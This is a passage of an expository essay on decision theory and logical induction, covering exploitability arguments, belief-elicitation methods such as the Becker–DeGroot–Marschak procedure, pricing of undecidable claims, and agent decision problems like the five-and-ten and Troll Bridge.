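Some reply to Thornley that agents with gaps do better if they commit to future choices in advance, and that these commitments in effect complete their preferences. Thornley answers that this reply considers only agents with a short-sighted rule for accepting trades, and that his policy needs no such commitments. Part of the disagreement is about what to call the result. An agent that passes up the egg with a dollar and ends up with the album acts, on that occasion, just like one that valued the album more. Over many occasions the two differ, because the agent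 with the gap may choose the other way next time.

The philosopher Adam Bales also rejected the argument in 2023, for different reasons. He noted that nobody had found a trade that guarantees a loss for agents that violate continuity, the axiom that a small enough risk of a bad outcome can always be worth taking. He also doubted that the benefits of avoiding exploitation outweigh the drawbacks. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can give them circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. An AI system loses nothing through a weakness that nobody can exploit, and people who want to take advantage of the system could lie to it instead. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when the agent distinguishes many states.

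Bales allows for the weaker conclusion that pressure to be competent may push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often and where others could actually exploit them. This is plausible, but it leaves open how strong that push is. Logical induction weakens the classical demand in a similar way, since it protects the reasoner only from opponents with limited computing power.

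His last objection is that expected-utility maximisation predicts very little. An agent with seemingly circular preferences may still be maximising expected utility. If it pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back, it may value the banana most at the first swap, the carrot at the second, and the apple at the third. An observer who can choose the utilities freely can fit any behaviour, just as one who can choose worlds freely can fit any prices. Predicting what an AI system will do therefore requires separate evidence about its goals, for example from studying how present training methods shape them.

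## Eliciting a logical inductor's prices from its bets

An observer who is free to assign an agent any utilities can fit any behaviour. But an experimenter can choose the agent's options, keeping the prizes the same and varying only the chance of winning, so that the agent's choices depend on its probabilities. Economists call this elicitation and have standard procedures for it.

### Finding the switching point

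In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published the best-known procedure for finding out what something is worth to a person. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, presents it as a list of questions that ask whether the person would rather have a cheeseburger or 1 cent, a cheeseburger or 2 cents, and so on up to 20 dollars. The experimenter then draws one question at random and gives the person whatever they chose in it. Lying about a question can only hurt the person, because if that question is drawn, they get the option they like less. Most people will switch from the cheeseburger to the money as the amount rises, so it is enough to ask at what amount they switch.

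To elicit a belief, the experimenter instead offers a choice between a prize if some claim is true and a known r per cent chance of the same prize. The agent's attitude to risk no longer matters, because the prize is the same in both options. Healy's main assumption is that the agent never prefers one random payment to another that is better whichever question comes up.

For Lipman's box, the procedure is as follows:

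1. The experimenter picks the claim "the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is not 1". A laptop can settle it at once, but the agent doesn't have one.
2. The agent considers 100 choices. In row r it can have 200 dollars if the claim is true, or an r per cent chance of 200 dollars, decided by dice.
3. The agent names the row at which it would start taking the dice.
4. The experimenter draws a row at random and pays out the option chosen in that row, computing the digit if necessary.

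An agent that thinks all ten digits are equally likely chooses the claim up to row 89, is indifferent in row 90, and chooses the dice from row 91. If it reported row 70 as its switching point, it would get the dice in rows 70 to 89, where it thinks the claim is 1 to 20 percentage points more likely to win. Averaged over all 100 rows, this lowers its estimated chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points and its expected winnings by 4.20 dollars. The experimenter must use real dice, because with another unknown digit in their place the agent would be comparing one logical uncertainty with another.

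A scoring rule is an alternative that needs only one question. The agent states a probability q and receives a payment that depends on q and on whether the claim is true. In *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) start with a rule that pays 2 − (1 − q)² if the claim is true and 2 − q² if it is false. An agent that wants the highest average payment should report its actual probability, but a cautious agent may report a different one. Sandroni and Shmaya therefore halve the score and make it the chance of winning a fixed prize. Reporting its actual probability is then best for any agent that prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that Lipman's box is full, reporting 0.9 gives it a 95.5 per cent chance of the prize, while reporting 0.8 or 1 gives it 95 per cent.

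These methods work less well on people who have not understood them. *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism* (Burfurd and Wilkening, 2025) reports an experiment in which subjects were told about two buckets, one with two dark balls and a light one, the other with two light balls and a dark one. A computer drew a ball from one of the buckets at random, and subjects reported how likely it was to have come from the first. The right answer is 2/3 after a dark ball and 1/3 after a light one. Subjects who had first taken a quiz on the procedure were off by 11 percentage points on average, and those who had not were off by 20. Some of the error may be a failure to work out the right answer, which follows logically from what the subjects knew, but the reports alone do not separate this from confusion about the payment.

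### Why an inductor's price is its switching point

A logical inductor's price for a sentence is by definition the rate at which it buys and sells shares in that sentence, so the procedure leaves no room for misunderstanding. Suppose we build an agent that accepts any trade at a better rate than the inductor's price and refuses any trade at a worse one. If the price is 40 cents, the agent buys a share for 39 cents and sells one for 41, so its switching point is 40 cents. We can therefore read an inductor's prices off its bets, but we learn nothing from them that isn't already in its list of prices. With Savage's theorem, by contrast, we can derive probabilities that the agent need not know it has.

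However, the price may not reflect any reasoning about the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm lists only finitely many sentences each day and gives every other sentence a price of 0. Until "the 10,000th digit is 1" and its negation appear on the list, the agent would give away shares in both, although one of them is certain to pay. An experimenter who finds a switching point of 0 should also ask about the negation. It will cost nearly a dollar if the inductor has learned that the sentence is false, and nothing if neither sentence is on the list.

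### An agent that values bundles at an inductor's prices

Imagine an agent that chooses between bundles of cash and shares, where selling a share counts as owning minus one. It values a bundle at

V = c + x₁P(A₁) + … + xₖP(Aₖ),

where c is the cash, xᵢ is the number of shares in sentence Aᵢ, and P(Aᵢ) is the inductor's price for that sentence today. It prefers bundles with higher values.

The agent's preferences are complete and transitive because it ranks bundles by their numerical values. These values are also additive, meaning that two bundles together are worth the sum of their separate values. Adding the same bundle to both options therefore never changes the agent's choice, much as Savage's sure-thing principle requires.

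However, the agent may violate dominance, the principle that an option that pays more in every possible case is better. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a day on which a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, one in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and one in Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. The agent values one share in each of the first two sentences at 95 cents together, so it would rather have 96 cents in cash, even though the two shares are certain to pay a dollar. It also prefers a share in Goldbach's conjecture, which might be false, to a share in "1 + 1 = 2". A trader can buy four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" from the agent and sell it three shares in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one in Goldbach's conjecture, paying a net $2.47. The agent considers this fair, but the trader's bundle is worth at least $3.

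The agent may also distinguish between logically equivalent bets. If it prices "A" at 40 cents and "not not A" at 50, it prefers a share in the second, although the two always pay the same. In Savage's framework these bets are one act. His method assigns a probability to an event, meaning a set of states, and here it would give the same event two probabilities. The experimenter therefore elicits a number for a sentence rather than for an event. "The digit is 1" and "the digit is neither 0 nor between 2 and 9" may get different numbers, so a careful experimenter records the exact wording.

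Choice theories whose bets are on sentences suit such an agent better. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's test, an agent sees that B implies A if adding B to a bet on A doesn't make the bet worth more to it. An inductor doesn't price lists of sentences, but it does price "A or B", which pays in the same cases as a bet on the list of A and B, so the experimenter can compare that price with the price of A. The inductor may fail the test on any given day. But suppose a fast program can write down a pair of sentences Aₙ and Bₙ for each day n, and the axioms prove that each Bₙ implies Aₙ. Then the difference between the day-n prices of "Aₙ or Bₙ" and Aₙ tends to zero as n grows.

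An experimenter can also use bundles to elicit conditional prices. Suppose "A and B" costs 30 cents and B costs 60. The experimenter buys one share in "A and B" and pays for it by selling half a share in B. If B is false, neither share pays. If B is true, the experimenter gains 50 cents if A is also true and loses 50 cents if it is not. This is the same as buying A for 50 cents in a bet that is off if B is false. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price as the ratio of these prices, here 30/60, capped at 1 because "A and B" may cost more than B on some days. They prove that an inductor's prices conditional on B form a logical inductor for the axioms with B added. An experimenter can therefore elicit the prices that an inductor for arithmetic would assign under a further axiom.

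### How far an elicited price is from coherence

By de Finetti's standard, an elicited price of 90 cents for a mathematical claim is always a mistake. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) take up Savage's question of how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn just by thinking or computing. They list two existing answers. One drops the requirement that an agent with probabilities for some claims also has them for all logical combinations of those claims. The other, from I. J. Good, uses an assistant, the "statistician's stooge", who keeps part of the evidence from the statistician. This gives up the principle that one should use all one's evidence.

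Their own proposal is to measure the agent's incoherence with an index they introduced in 1999. A rate of incoherence is the loss that a bookie can guarantee, relative to the size of the bets. If we measure size by the number of shares, an agent that prices the true sentence "the digit is not 1" at 90 cents has a rate of 10 cents per share. At 50 cents the rate would be 50, and once the agent has computed the digit it falls to 0. In this sense, 90 cents is a better price than 50, and calculation improves the price. But the agent cannot work out its rate for this sentence until it has found the digit, so the rate can be used to grade an elicited price only afterwards.

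### What can distort the reading

#### Money may be worth more in some states

Savage's method assumes that a sum of money has the same utility in every state. Karni (2008) argues in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that no choice between Savage's acts could refute this assumption, and that without it infinitely many probability functions fit the same choices. If we assign each state s any positive number γ(s), within some bound, we can multiply the probability of s by γ(s), divide the utility of every consequence in s by γ(s), and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 without changing the agent's ranking of acts.

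In Lipman's example, suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the digit is not 1 and its utility is equal to dollars. If γ is 1 when the digit is not 1 and 3 when it is, the new probabilities are 0.9/1.2 = 75 per cent and 0.3/1.2 = 25 per cent, and a dollar is worth only a third as much if the digit is 1. The box is then worth 0.75 × 200 = 150 units, the same as a sure 180 dollars (0.75 × 180 + 0.25 × 60) or a 90 per cent chance of 200 dollars from the dice. The agent switches at row 90 under either description, so the experimenter cannot tell whether it is 90 or 75 per cent sure. Both descriptions obey the laws of probability, unlike Zynda's alternatives.

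It would be odd for anyone to value money differently depending on a digit of the square root of 2. But a mathematician whose career rests on a conjecture might value money differently depending on whether it is true, because she would need the money more if it turned out to be false. An agent built on an inductor avoids this problem if it values only dollars, but not if it has other goals that the claim affects.

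Karni's solution is to observe which actions the agent chooses as well as which bets. For example, someone may follow a diet to lower their risk of heart disease and also buy insurance that pays out if they fall ill. Actions that change how likely each outcome is can reveal which bets leave the person equally well off whatever happens, and those bets provide the fixed point that Savage had to assume. But no action can change a digit of the square root of 2, so it is hard to see how this would work for mathematical claims.

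#### Bets may take a long time to settle

At 3 per cent interest, a dollar in 20 years is worth 55 cents today. If a claim will certainly be proved in 20 years, an agent may refuse to pay more than 55 cents for a share in it. Paying the dice prize on the same date as the share removes this effect, but only if that date doesn't depend on the answer.

Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of a conjecture. It expects a counterexample very soon if the conjecture is false, but a proof only after so many years that money paid then is worth half as much as money paid now. A bet on the conjecture is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the prize. A dice bet that wins the same prize with probability r, and pays when the question is settled, is worth r × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.55r. The agent therefore switches from the conjecture to the dice when r reaches about 82 per cent, instead of 90. This is an instance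 of Karni's problem, because money is worth less to the agent if the conjecture is true. The experimenter can largely avoid the problem by putting the prize in an account that earns interest until the question is settled.

A logical inductor's prices are not discounted for the time a bet takes to pay out, because the logical induction criterion sets no deadline for a trader's gains. This makes the prices easier to interpret as probabilities, but a buyer who wants the money soon would not pay that much.

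#### The stakes change how much the agent thinks

Large stakes make cautious agents place bets that don't match their beliefs, which is why de Finetti assumed small stakes. Rewarding agents with chances of winning a prize removes this problem. But small stakes give agents little reason to be accurate. Under Sandroni and Shmaya's rule, which uses chances of a prize, an error of 10 percentage points reduces the chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

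Claims that the agent could work out cause a further difficulty, because a bigger prize can justify more thinking. For a prize of 2 dollars, it isn't worth calculating the 10,000th digit by hand, so the agent switches at row 90. For 2 million dollars, it would spend weeks on the calculation, if the experimenter allowed it, and then switch at one end of the list. A sensible agent can therefore break Savage's fourth axiom, which requires that the size of the prize make no difference to which of two events an agent would rather bet on. The experimenter has to fix the time allowed as well as the prize, and the result is the agent's probability after that much thought.

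#### Prices move while the experimenter asks

An inductor's price for a sentence can change every day. Suppose it is 40 cents on Monday and 60 cents on Tuesday. On Monday, an agent with these prices prefers a 50 per cent chance of a dollar to a share in the sentence. On Tuesday, it prefers the share to a 55 per cent chance of a dollar. If the experimenter combines the two answers, the agent seems to prefer a 50 per cent chance to a 55 per cent chance.

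Asking for the switching point in a single question avoids this. But Healy reports that in an experiment he ran with a colleague in 2018, people answered truthfully when each row had its own screen and the order was random, and did not when all the rows were on one screen. Separate questions give a person more time to think between answers, so with mathematical claims, getting truthful answers conflicts with limiting that time. With a program, the experimenter can avoid this conflict by saving its state, running a fresh copy for each row, and getting 100 answers from the same moment.

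### Claims that no proof settles

Healy warns that an experimenter must be able to observe whether an event occurred and show the subject the result before the experiment ends. He knows of no strictly truthful procedure for other events and imagines that none is possible.

One example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Suppose an experimenter offers an agent 200 dollars if the hypothesis is proved from those axioms, and makes the same offer for its negation. Neither bet ever pays, so an agent that cares only about money would take the dice from the first row both times. The experimenter would conclude that the agent gives each claim a probability of almost zero.

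A logical inductor over those axioms, by contrast, has prices for the hypothesis and its negation that add up to a dollar in the limit, and neither price tends to 0. This is because the criterion values shares by their worth in the plausible worlds, and exactly one of the two sentences is true in each of those worlds. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that without this way of valuing shares, the inductor would just be a prediction market about which sentences will be proved.

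The limiting price is partly arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the axioms don't refute a sentence, its limiting price is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. A similar bound keeps the price below 1 dollar if the axioms don't prove the sentence. If the axioms do neither and the sentence is short, its limiting price therefore can't be extremely close to 0 or 1 dollar unless C is tiny. But C depends on the inductor, so the bounds don't determine the price. Two inductors may settle on different prices for the continuum hypothesis, and nothing the deductive process publishes later will show which was better.

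The price of a general claim may also diverge from the prices of its instances. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the price of "the number m encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic" tends to 0 for every m. Yet the price of "some number encodes such a proof" stays above 0, because the axioms cannot refute it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh see it as a limitation that the framework, unlike probability theory, does not connect a "there is" claim with its instances.

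#### Markets that pay on proof

According to Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, real prediction markets on such questions are often about whether someone will prove a claim, not whether it is true. Suppose two contracts had been sold in 2016, one paying a dollar if someone proved the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2025 and the other paying a dollar if someone proved it by the end of 2026. Williams reports that Alpöge announced his proof on November 20, 2026, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later, so the first contract would have paid nothing and the second a dollar. A mathematician who was 95 per cent sure the hypothesis was true might reasonably have paid 10 cents for either.

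A market's price can get closer to the probability that a claim is true if all bets are refunded when the question is still open at the deadline. If the probability of a proof by the deadline is 10 per cent and that of a refutation is 1 per cent, the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the claim is proved is 10/11 of a dollar, or about 91 cents. This is the probability that the claim is true given that someone settles it in time. If false conjectures are settled sooner than true ones, the price will be lower than the probability that the claim is true.

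#### Where computable assets and scoring rules cannot exist

Calculation can settle some claims in only one direction. If there is an odd perfect number, a search will find it, so a share in the claim that one exists can pay when the search succeeds. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a search will find a counterexample, so the holder of a share in the conjecture can receive a dollar at once and return it if a counterexample is found. The twin prime conjecture, which states that for every number N there is a pair of primes above N that differ by 2, is harder because no finite search can confirm or refute it, although a proof might do either.

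Logicians classify claims by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate before a condition that a computer can check. A Σ₁ claim begins "there is an x", and a Π₁ claim begins "for every x". A Σ₂ claim begins "there is an x such that for every y", and a Π₂ claim begins "for every x there is a y". The twin prime conjecture is Π₂. The claim about the digit in Lipman's box is below all of these, because one finite calculation settles it.

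Checking ever larger finite parts of a Σ₂ claim is not a reliable way to price it. Under this method, a share is worth a dollar on day t if some x up to t passes the test for every y up to t. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the counterexample "there is a number x that is at least as large as every number y". This claim is false, but on day t the number t passes, so the share is worth a dollar every day.

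They prove that no better rule works in general. An asset mechanism computes a value for each claim on each day, and the value tends to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. Under a scoring mechanism, the payment for a report of probability p tends to log p if the claim is true and to log(1 − p) if it is false. Their lemma shows that neither kind of mechanism exists for any class that includes all Σ₄ claims or all Π₄ claims. The statement that a computable value tends to 1 has the form "for every margin there is a day such that on every later day the value is within that margin of 1", which is Π₃. A mechanism would therefore turn every claim in the class into a Π₃ claim with the same truth value, which is impossible by a standard result in logic.

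A similar argument excludes Σ₂ and Π₂ claims. If the value must tend to 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, then the claim is true exactly when the value exceeds 1/2 on every day after some point, which is a Σ₂ condition. It is also true exactly when the value exceeds 1/2 on infinitely many days, which is a Π₂ condition. A mechanism would therefore translate each class into the other, which is impossible. So no computable rule can pay out correctly on all claims of the same form as the twin prime conjecture. For any single claim, one of the rules "always pay 1 dollar" and "always pay nothing" is correct, but we may not know which.

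Logical inductors do not contradict this result, because their prices don't tend to the truth on sentences that the axioms leave open.

#### Betting on a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose selling the right to play a game instead, in which a Verifier tries to show that the claim is true and a Falsifier tries to show that it is false. If the claim begins with "there is an x", the Verifier names a finite set of candidates for x. If it begins with "for every x", the Falsifier names them. The players repeat this with the remaining claim until a computer can check it, and the Verifier wins a dollar if that last claim is true. The price of a share is what traders will pay to play as the Verifier.

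For the false claim that there is a largest number, the Verifier might name 100, and the Falsifier answers 101 and wins. For the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier names a number and the Verifier has to produce a pair of twin primes above it. Finding such a pair is easy if the number has 100 digits and hopeless in practice if it has a trillion.

The game always ends, so the shares can pay out. If one of the programs in the market has a strategy that beats every opponent, the price of the claim tends to a dollar. But the price also depends on how good the players are at finding examples, as well as on whether the claim is true. Someone might be certain that a suitable x exists and still pay little for a share because they don't know how large x is. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept this and relate it to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that you can prove something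 exists only if you can construct it.

### Why no finite record identifies a logical inductor

An experimenter who elicits an agent's prices every day for years still can't tell from the record whether the agent is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if someone sets all its prices to 0 on the 23rd day.

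The proof turns a trader that exploits one sequence into a trader that exploits the other. Suppose the sequences agree from day N onwards, and a trader exploits the first. A second trader uses the same strategy against the second sequence, but whenever the strategy refers to a price from before day N, the trader substitutes the price from the first sequence. From day N on, the two traders place the same orders at the same prices. Their gains from the earlier days may differ, but only by a fixed amount. The first trader's possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not, so the same is true of the second.

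Suppose the record covers a thousand days and shows A at 40 cents and "not A" at 30 every day. The agent is a logical inductor if it follows Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm afterwards, but not if it prices every sentence at 50 cents from then on. A perfect record of a thousand days, with every theorem at a dollar, could also come from a logical inductor or from an agent that isn't one.

Many of the classical conditions are different, because a few choices can refute them:

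| Condition | Example of a record that refutes it |
|---|---|
| Transitive preferences | The agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Sure-thing principle | It prefers a bet on horse B to a bet on horse A, but reverses this when both bets also pay if C wins |
| De Finetti's coherence | It prices A at 40 cents and "not A" at 30 |
| Savage's sixth axiom, on dividing the states ever more finely | None |
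| Logical induction criterion | None |

The first three refutations depend on the agent not changing its mind between answers. A reasoner still thinking about a conjecture may have good reason to prefer A to B in the morning and B to A in the afternoon, so the experimenter has to elicit all the answers at the same stage of its thinking.

We can sometimes learn more from how an agent works than from its bets. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm is a logical inductor by reasoning about the program, without observing any prices. A finite record of prices can also refute the narrower claim that an agent runs a particular version of that algorithm, because that version's prices are fixed in advance and a single different price is enough. In practice, though, computing the prices for comparison would take far too long.

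### What can be elicited

If a claim can be settled on the spot, an experimenter can elicit an agent's probability for the sentence that states it, after a given amount of thought, provided that money is worth the same to the agent whether the claim is true or false. A logical inductor needs no such experiment because it lists its prices, including those for sentences that nothing will settle. For such sentences, no known bet gives a separate agent that cares only about being paid a reason to report honestly. Elicitation also cannot give an inductor a single probability for an event that it describes in two ways and prices differently, or show that an agent is an inductor.

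## Choosing actions with beliefs about unproved claims

An agent can use its prices for unproved claims to choose between options. For each option, it multiplies every payoff by the price of the sentence that payoff depends on, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. In Lipman's example, this rule favours the box, valued at 180 dollars, over the sure 100 dollars. The price can be quite inaccurate without changing the choice, because any price above 50 cents favours the box.

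This rule is enough if the claim does not depend on what the agent chooses and nobody set the payoffs by predicting the agent. Both conditions hold for the box, since the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is the same whether or not the agent takes the box. If the box were instead empty whenever the agent was going to take it, the agent could not choose by looking up a price, because the right price would depend on the choice.

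### Whether to calculate first

Even in the simple case, the agent can often think for longer before it chooses. If it knew the digit, it would take the box when the box was full and the 100 dollars when it was not. At a price of 90 cents, this would bring in 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 190 dollars on average. Knowing the digit is therefore worth up to 10 dollars, and the agent should do the calculation only if it costs less than that. The value is highest when the two options look equally good:

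| Price of "the box is full" | Average payoff without knowing the digit | Average payoff knowing it | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $100 (take the money) | $130 | $30 |
| $0.50 | $100 (either option) | $150 | $50 |
| $0.90 | $180 (take the box) | $190 | $10 |
| $0.99 | $198 (take the box) | $199 | $1 |

A partial answer is worth something only if it could change the choice. Suppose the agent can pay a friend with a laptop to tell it whether the digit is odd. Even if the digit is odd, it is 1 with probability only 1/5, so the box is worth 160 dollars and the agent still takes it. Learning whether the digit is below 3 doesn't change the choice either, because the box is worth at least 133 dollars whatever the answer. But from both answers together, the agent can tell whether the digit is 1, and that information is worth 10 dollars. If each answer costs 3 dollars, an agent that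 values questions one at a time buys neither, although buying both would leave it 4 dollars better off on average.

Neither standard supplies this step. An agent that satisfies Savage's axioms gains nothing by calculating, because it already acts as if it knew the digit, and a model with impossible worlds only describes choices. A logical inductor assigns prices to the claim and to sentences about its own later prices, so an agent could use these to estimate what it would gain by waiting. However, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm cannot concentrate the extra time on one digit, and the criterion includes no penalty for the time.

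The agent may not know how long the calculation would take, and finding out takes effort too. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, studied this regress with an earlier version of the box. The agent chooses between 100 dollars and f(1) dollars, where f is a complicated function whose definition it can see. For example, f(1) might be 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 otherwise. The agent could use a calculator, but may not know whether its calculator can handle the function. It could buy a book of algorithms, but it would first have to judge whether the book is worth the price.

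Lipman's model starts with the two basic options and a set of states that describe the agent's uncertainty about them. A computation gives the agent information about the state. A decision procedure is a plan that at each step either computes something or picks an option, depending on the results so far. The modeller adds all these procedures to the list of options. This creates new uncertainty, for instance about how much computation the procedures take, so the modeller adds more states, which allow new procedures. Lipman looks for a point at which the list contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the list.

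Rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on are not always enough, because a plan that uses a computation from each round in turn may belong to none of them. Lipman proves that the process stops if the modeller continues past all the finite rounds, as set theorists count beyond the whole numbers, provided that no single computation reveals too many aspects of the uncertainty. The finite rounds are enough if each computation has finitely many possible outputs and reveals finitely many aspects, and every plan has a limit on its number of steps.

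A modeller can therefore consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the option it perceives as best, even when the options include more thinking. But the modeller constructs this description and takes the agent's perceptions as given, so the agent still needs its own rule for when to stop thinking. For the box, no amount of thinking can be worth more than 10 dollars, including thinking about which method to use, so the agent can rule out a long calculation without analysing it.

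### When the agent's own action is an uncertain claim

If the agent is a computer program, "this program will take the box" is a mathematical claim, just like a claim about a digit. Savage's theorem gives the agent no probability for it, because the theorem assigns probabilities only to sets of states, and "I will take the box" is not a set of states (Elliott 2017, *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction*). Some philosophers welcome this result because they think that nobody can have a probability for an act while deciding whether to do it. Elliott finds their view implausible.

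*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In that framework, propositions about the agent's own acts have probabilities and utilities, just as other propositions do. One can then choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it, a rule called evidential decision theory.

A logical inductor can price sentences about programs, so an agent can apply the same rule using the inductor's conditional prices. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) credit Scott Garrabrant with pointing out that this fails because the agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently.

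#### The five and the ten

Suppose the agent can take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note each day. It takes the 5 if its inductor's expected payoff is higher conditional on taking the 5 than on taking the 10, and otherwise takes the 10. The agent might take the 5 every day, even though the problem looks easy.

Garrabrant imagines running the algorithm with one trader that starts with most of the money. The trader bets heavily that taking the 5 will pay 5 dollars and that taking the 10 will pay nothing. The agent then takes the 5, so the first prediction is correct. The bets about the 10 lapse because the agent did not take it. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day.

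*Passing Troll Bridge*, a later post on the same problems, finds a gap in this argument. In the original algorithm, traders may place orders of any size if they cannot lose money in any plausible world. Once the deductive process has proved that taking the 10 pays 10 dollars, a small trader can bet on this without limit and overwhelm the rich trader. The post conjectures that a suitable order of proofs could lead any given inductor to either note. If this is right, the criterion alone does not ensure that an agent takes the larger note.

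One way to avoid the problem is to raise every sentence's price to 1 dollar as soon as it has a proof, and to keep the prices consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The agent then expects to get 10 dollars if it takes the 10, so it takes the 10.

#### Forced exploration

Another remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. For example, it could take the 10 whenever its inductor's price for "I will take the 10" falls below 1 cent, and do the same for the 5. Bets about both notes then take effect often enough for traders to correct false prices. The agent learns to take the 10 on about 99 per cent of days.

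However, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions would try the inferior action about 100 times, and some actions are too dangerous to try even once. An action can also have different consequences when the agent takes it to explore than when the agent takes it for its own sake.

Suppose the agent also receives 100 dollars times its inductor's price for "I will take the 5". If it usually took the 5, this price would be about 99 cents and it would receive about 104 dollars a day. But the price is already fixed when the agent acts, and it can't be used to predict which days the agent will explore. So on any day, taking the 10 earns the agent 5 dollars more than taking the 5. The agent learns to take the 10, the price of "I will take the 5" falls to about 1 cent, and the agent receives about 11 dollars a day.

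This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already set the payoffs according to a prediction of what the agent will do. People who think the agent should treat the prediction as fixed would defend taking the 10, even though the agent ends up with less.

#### Choosing a policy before learning a fact

Garrabrant's other objection concerns information that the agent would have been better off ignoring. The agent has seen the result of a fair coin flip. A powerful predictor has not seen it, but can work out what the agent would do in either case. The agent again chooses between the 5 and the 10. If the coin shows heads, the agent also receives 100 dollars multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the 5 on tails.

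Before seeing the coin, the agent would want to take the 10 on heads and the 5 on tails, which pays 110 dollars on heads and 5 on tails, or 57.50 on average. But after seeing tails, the agent has no reason to take the 5, because the bonus is no longer available. It therefore takes the 10 every time and averages 10 dollars. Poker players face a similar problem, since a player who always plays weak hands weakly reveals when they have a strong one.

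In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses its whole policy using the probabilities it had before it learned anything. This is simple for a coin flip, but Garrabrant did not know how to do it for logical facts, because a logical inductor has no fixed starting beliefs to return to. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about when expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time under several versions of updateless decision theory.

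#### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski has used the Troll Bridge problem to show that combining exploration with respect for proofs can make an agent choose badly. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge holds, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which here means crossing to explore or crossing when the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. When it is not exploring, the agent takes the option with the higher expected value, so it would cross if it expected the bridge to hold.

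The argument uses Löb's theorem (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). If arithmetic proves the implication "if P is provable, then P is true", then arithmetic proves P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses today, the bridge blows up".

1. Assume that P is provable, and that the agent has found the proof.
2. The agent then expects to lose 10 by crossing and 0 by wading, so it wades unless it is exploring or the axioms are inconsistent.
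3. If it crosses anyway, one of those two exceptions must apply, and in both cases the troll blows up the bridge. So P is true.
4. Arithmetic can follow steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if P is provable, then P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P.

The agent eventually finds this proof and stops crossing, perhaps after years of crossing safely. It still explores occasionally, and the troll blows up the bridge each time, which seems to confirm the proof. The agent would still wade if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit instead of 10, because it is certain the bridge would explode and so sees no chance of gaining 10.

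Defending the agent on the grounds that crossing would show a flaw in its reasoning is circular, because the reasoning would be flawed only because the agent had already decided that crossing was bad. Similarly, a chess player cannot reject a move because only a fool would play it, since the player has to work out what follows from the move before calling it foolish.

According to *Passing Troll Bridge*, an inductor probably fails in this way if it raises a sentence's price to 1 dollar as soon as the sentence is proved, the same change that solved the problem of the two notes. The post also describes a modified algorithm that probably crosses. It limits how many shares each trader can buy and adds a rich trader that bets on a safe crossing whenever the price falls too low. Because most crossings are safe, anyone who bets against this trader tends to lose money.

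The post does not prove one step of its proof, about gamblers running out of money, and it assumes that news of safe crossings arrives without bias. The modified prices are not strictly a logical inductor, though they keep the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved. Whether the agent crosses therefore depends on a trader that its designer added for that purpose.

### Testing advice by acting on it

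Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea of exploitability directly to choices. Each day, their agent faces a new decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what rewards the other options would have given. The agent tries to do well only on the current day's problem and ignores how its choice affects later ones.

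Each day the agent also states an estimate of its reward. It compares itself with a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each day a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** The agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the long run.
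- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have evidence against it. It must sometimes test the hypothesis by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all test days, of the reward minus the promise, and this record must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

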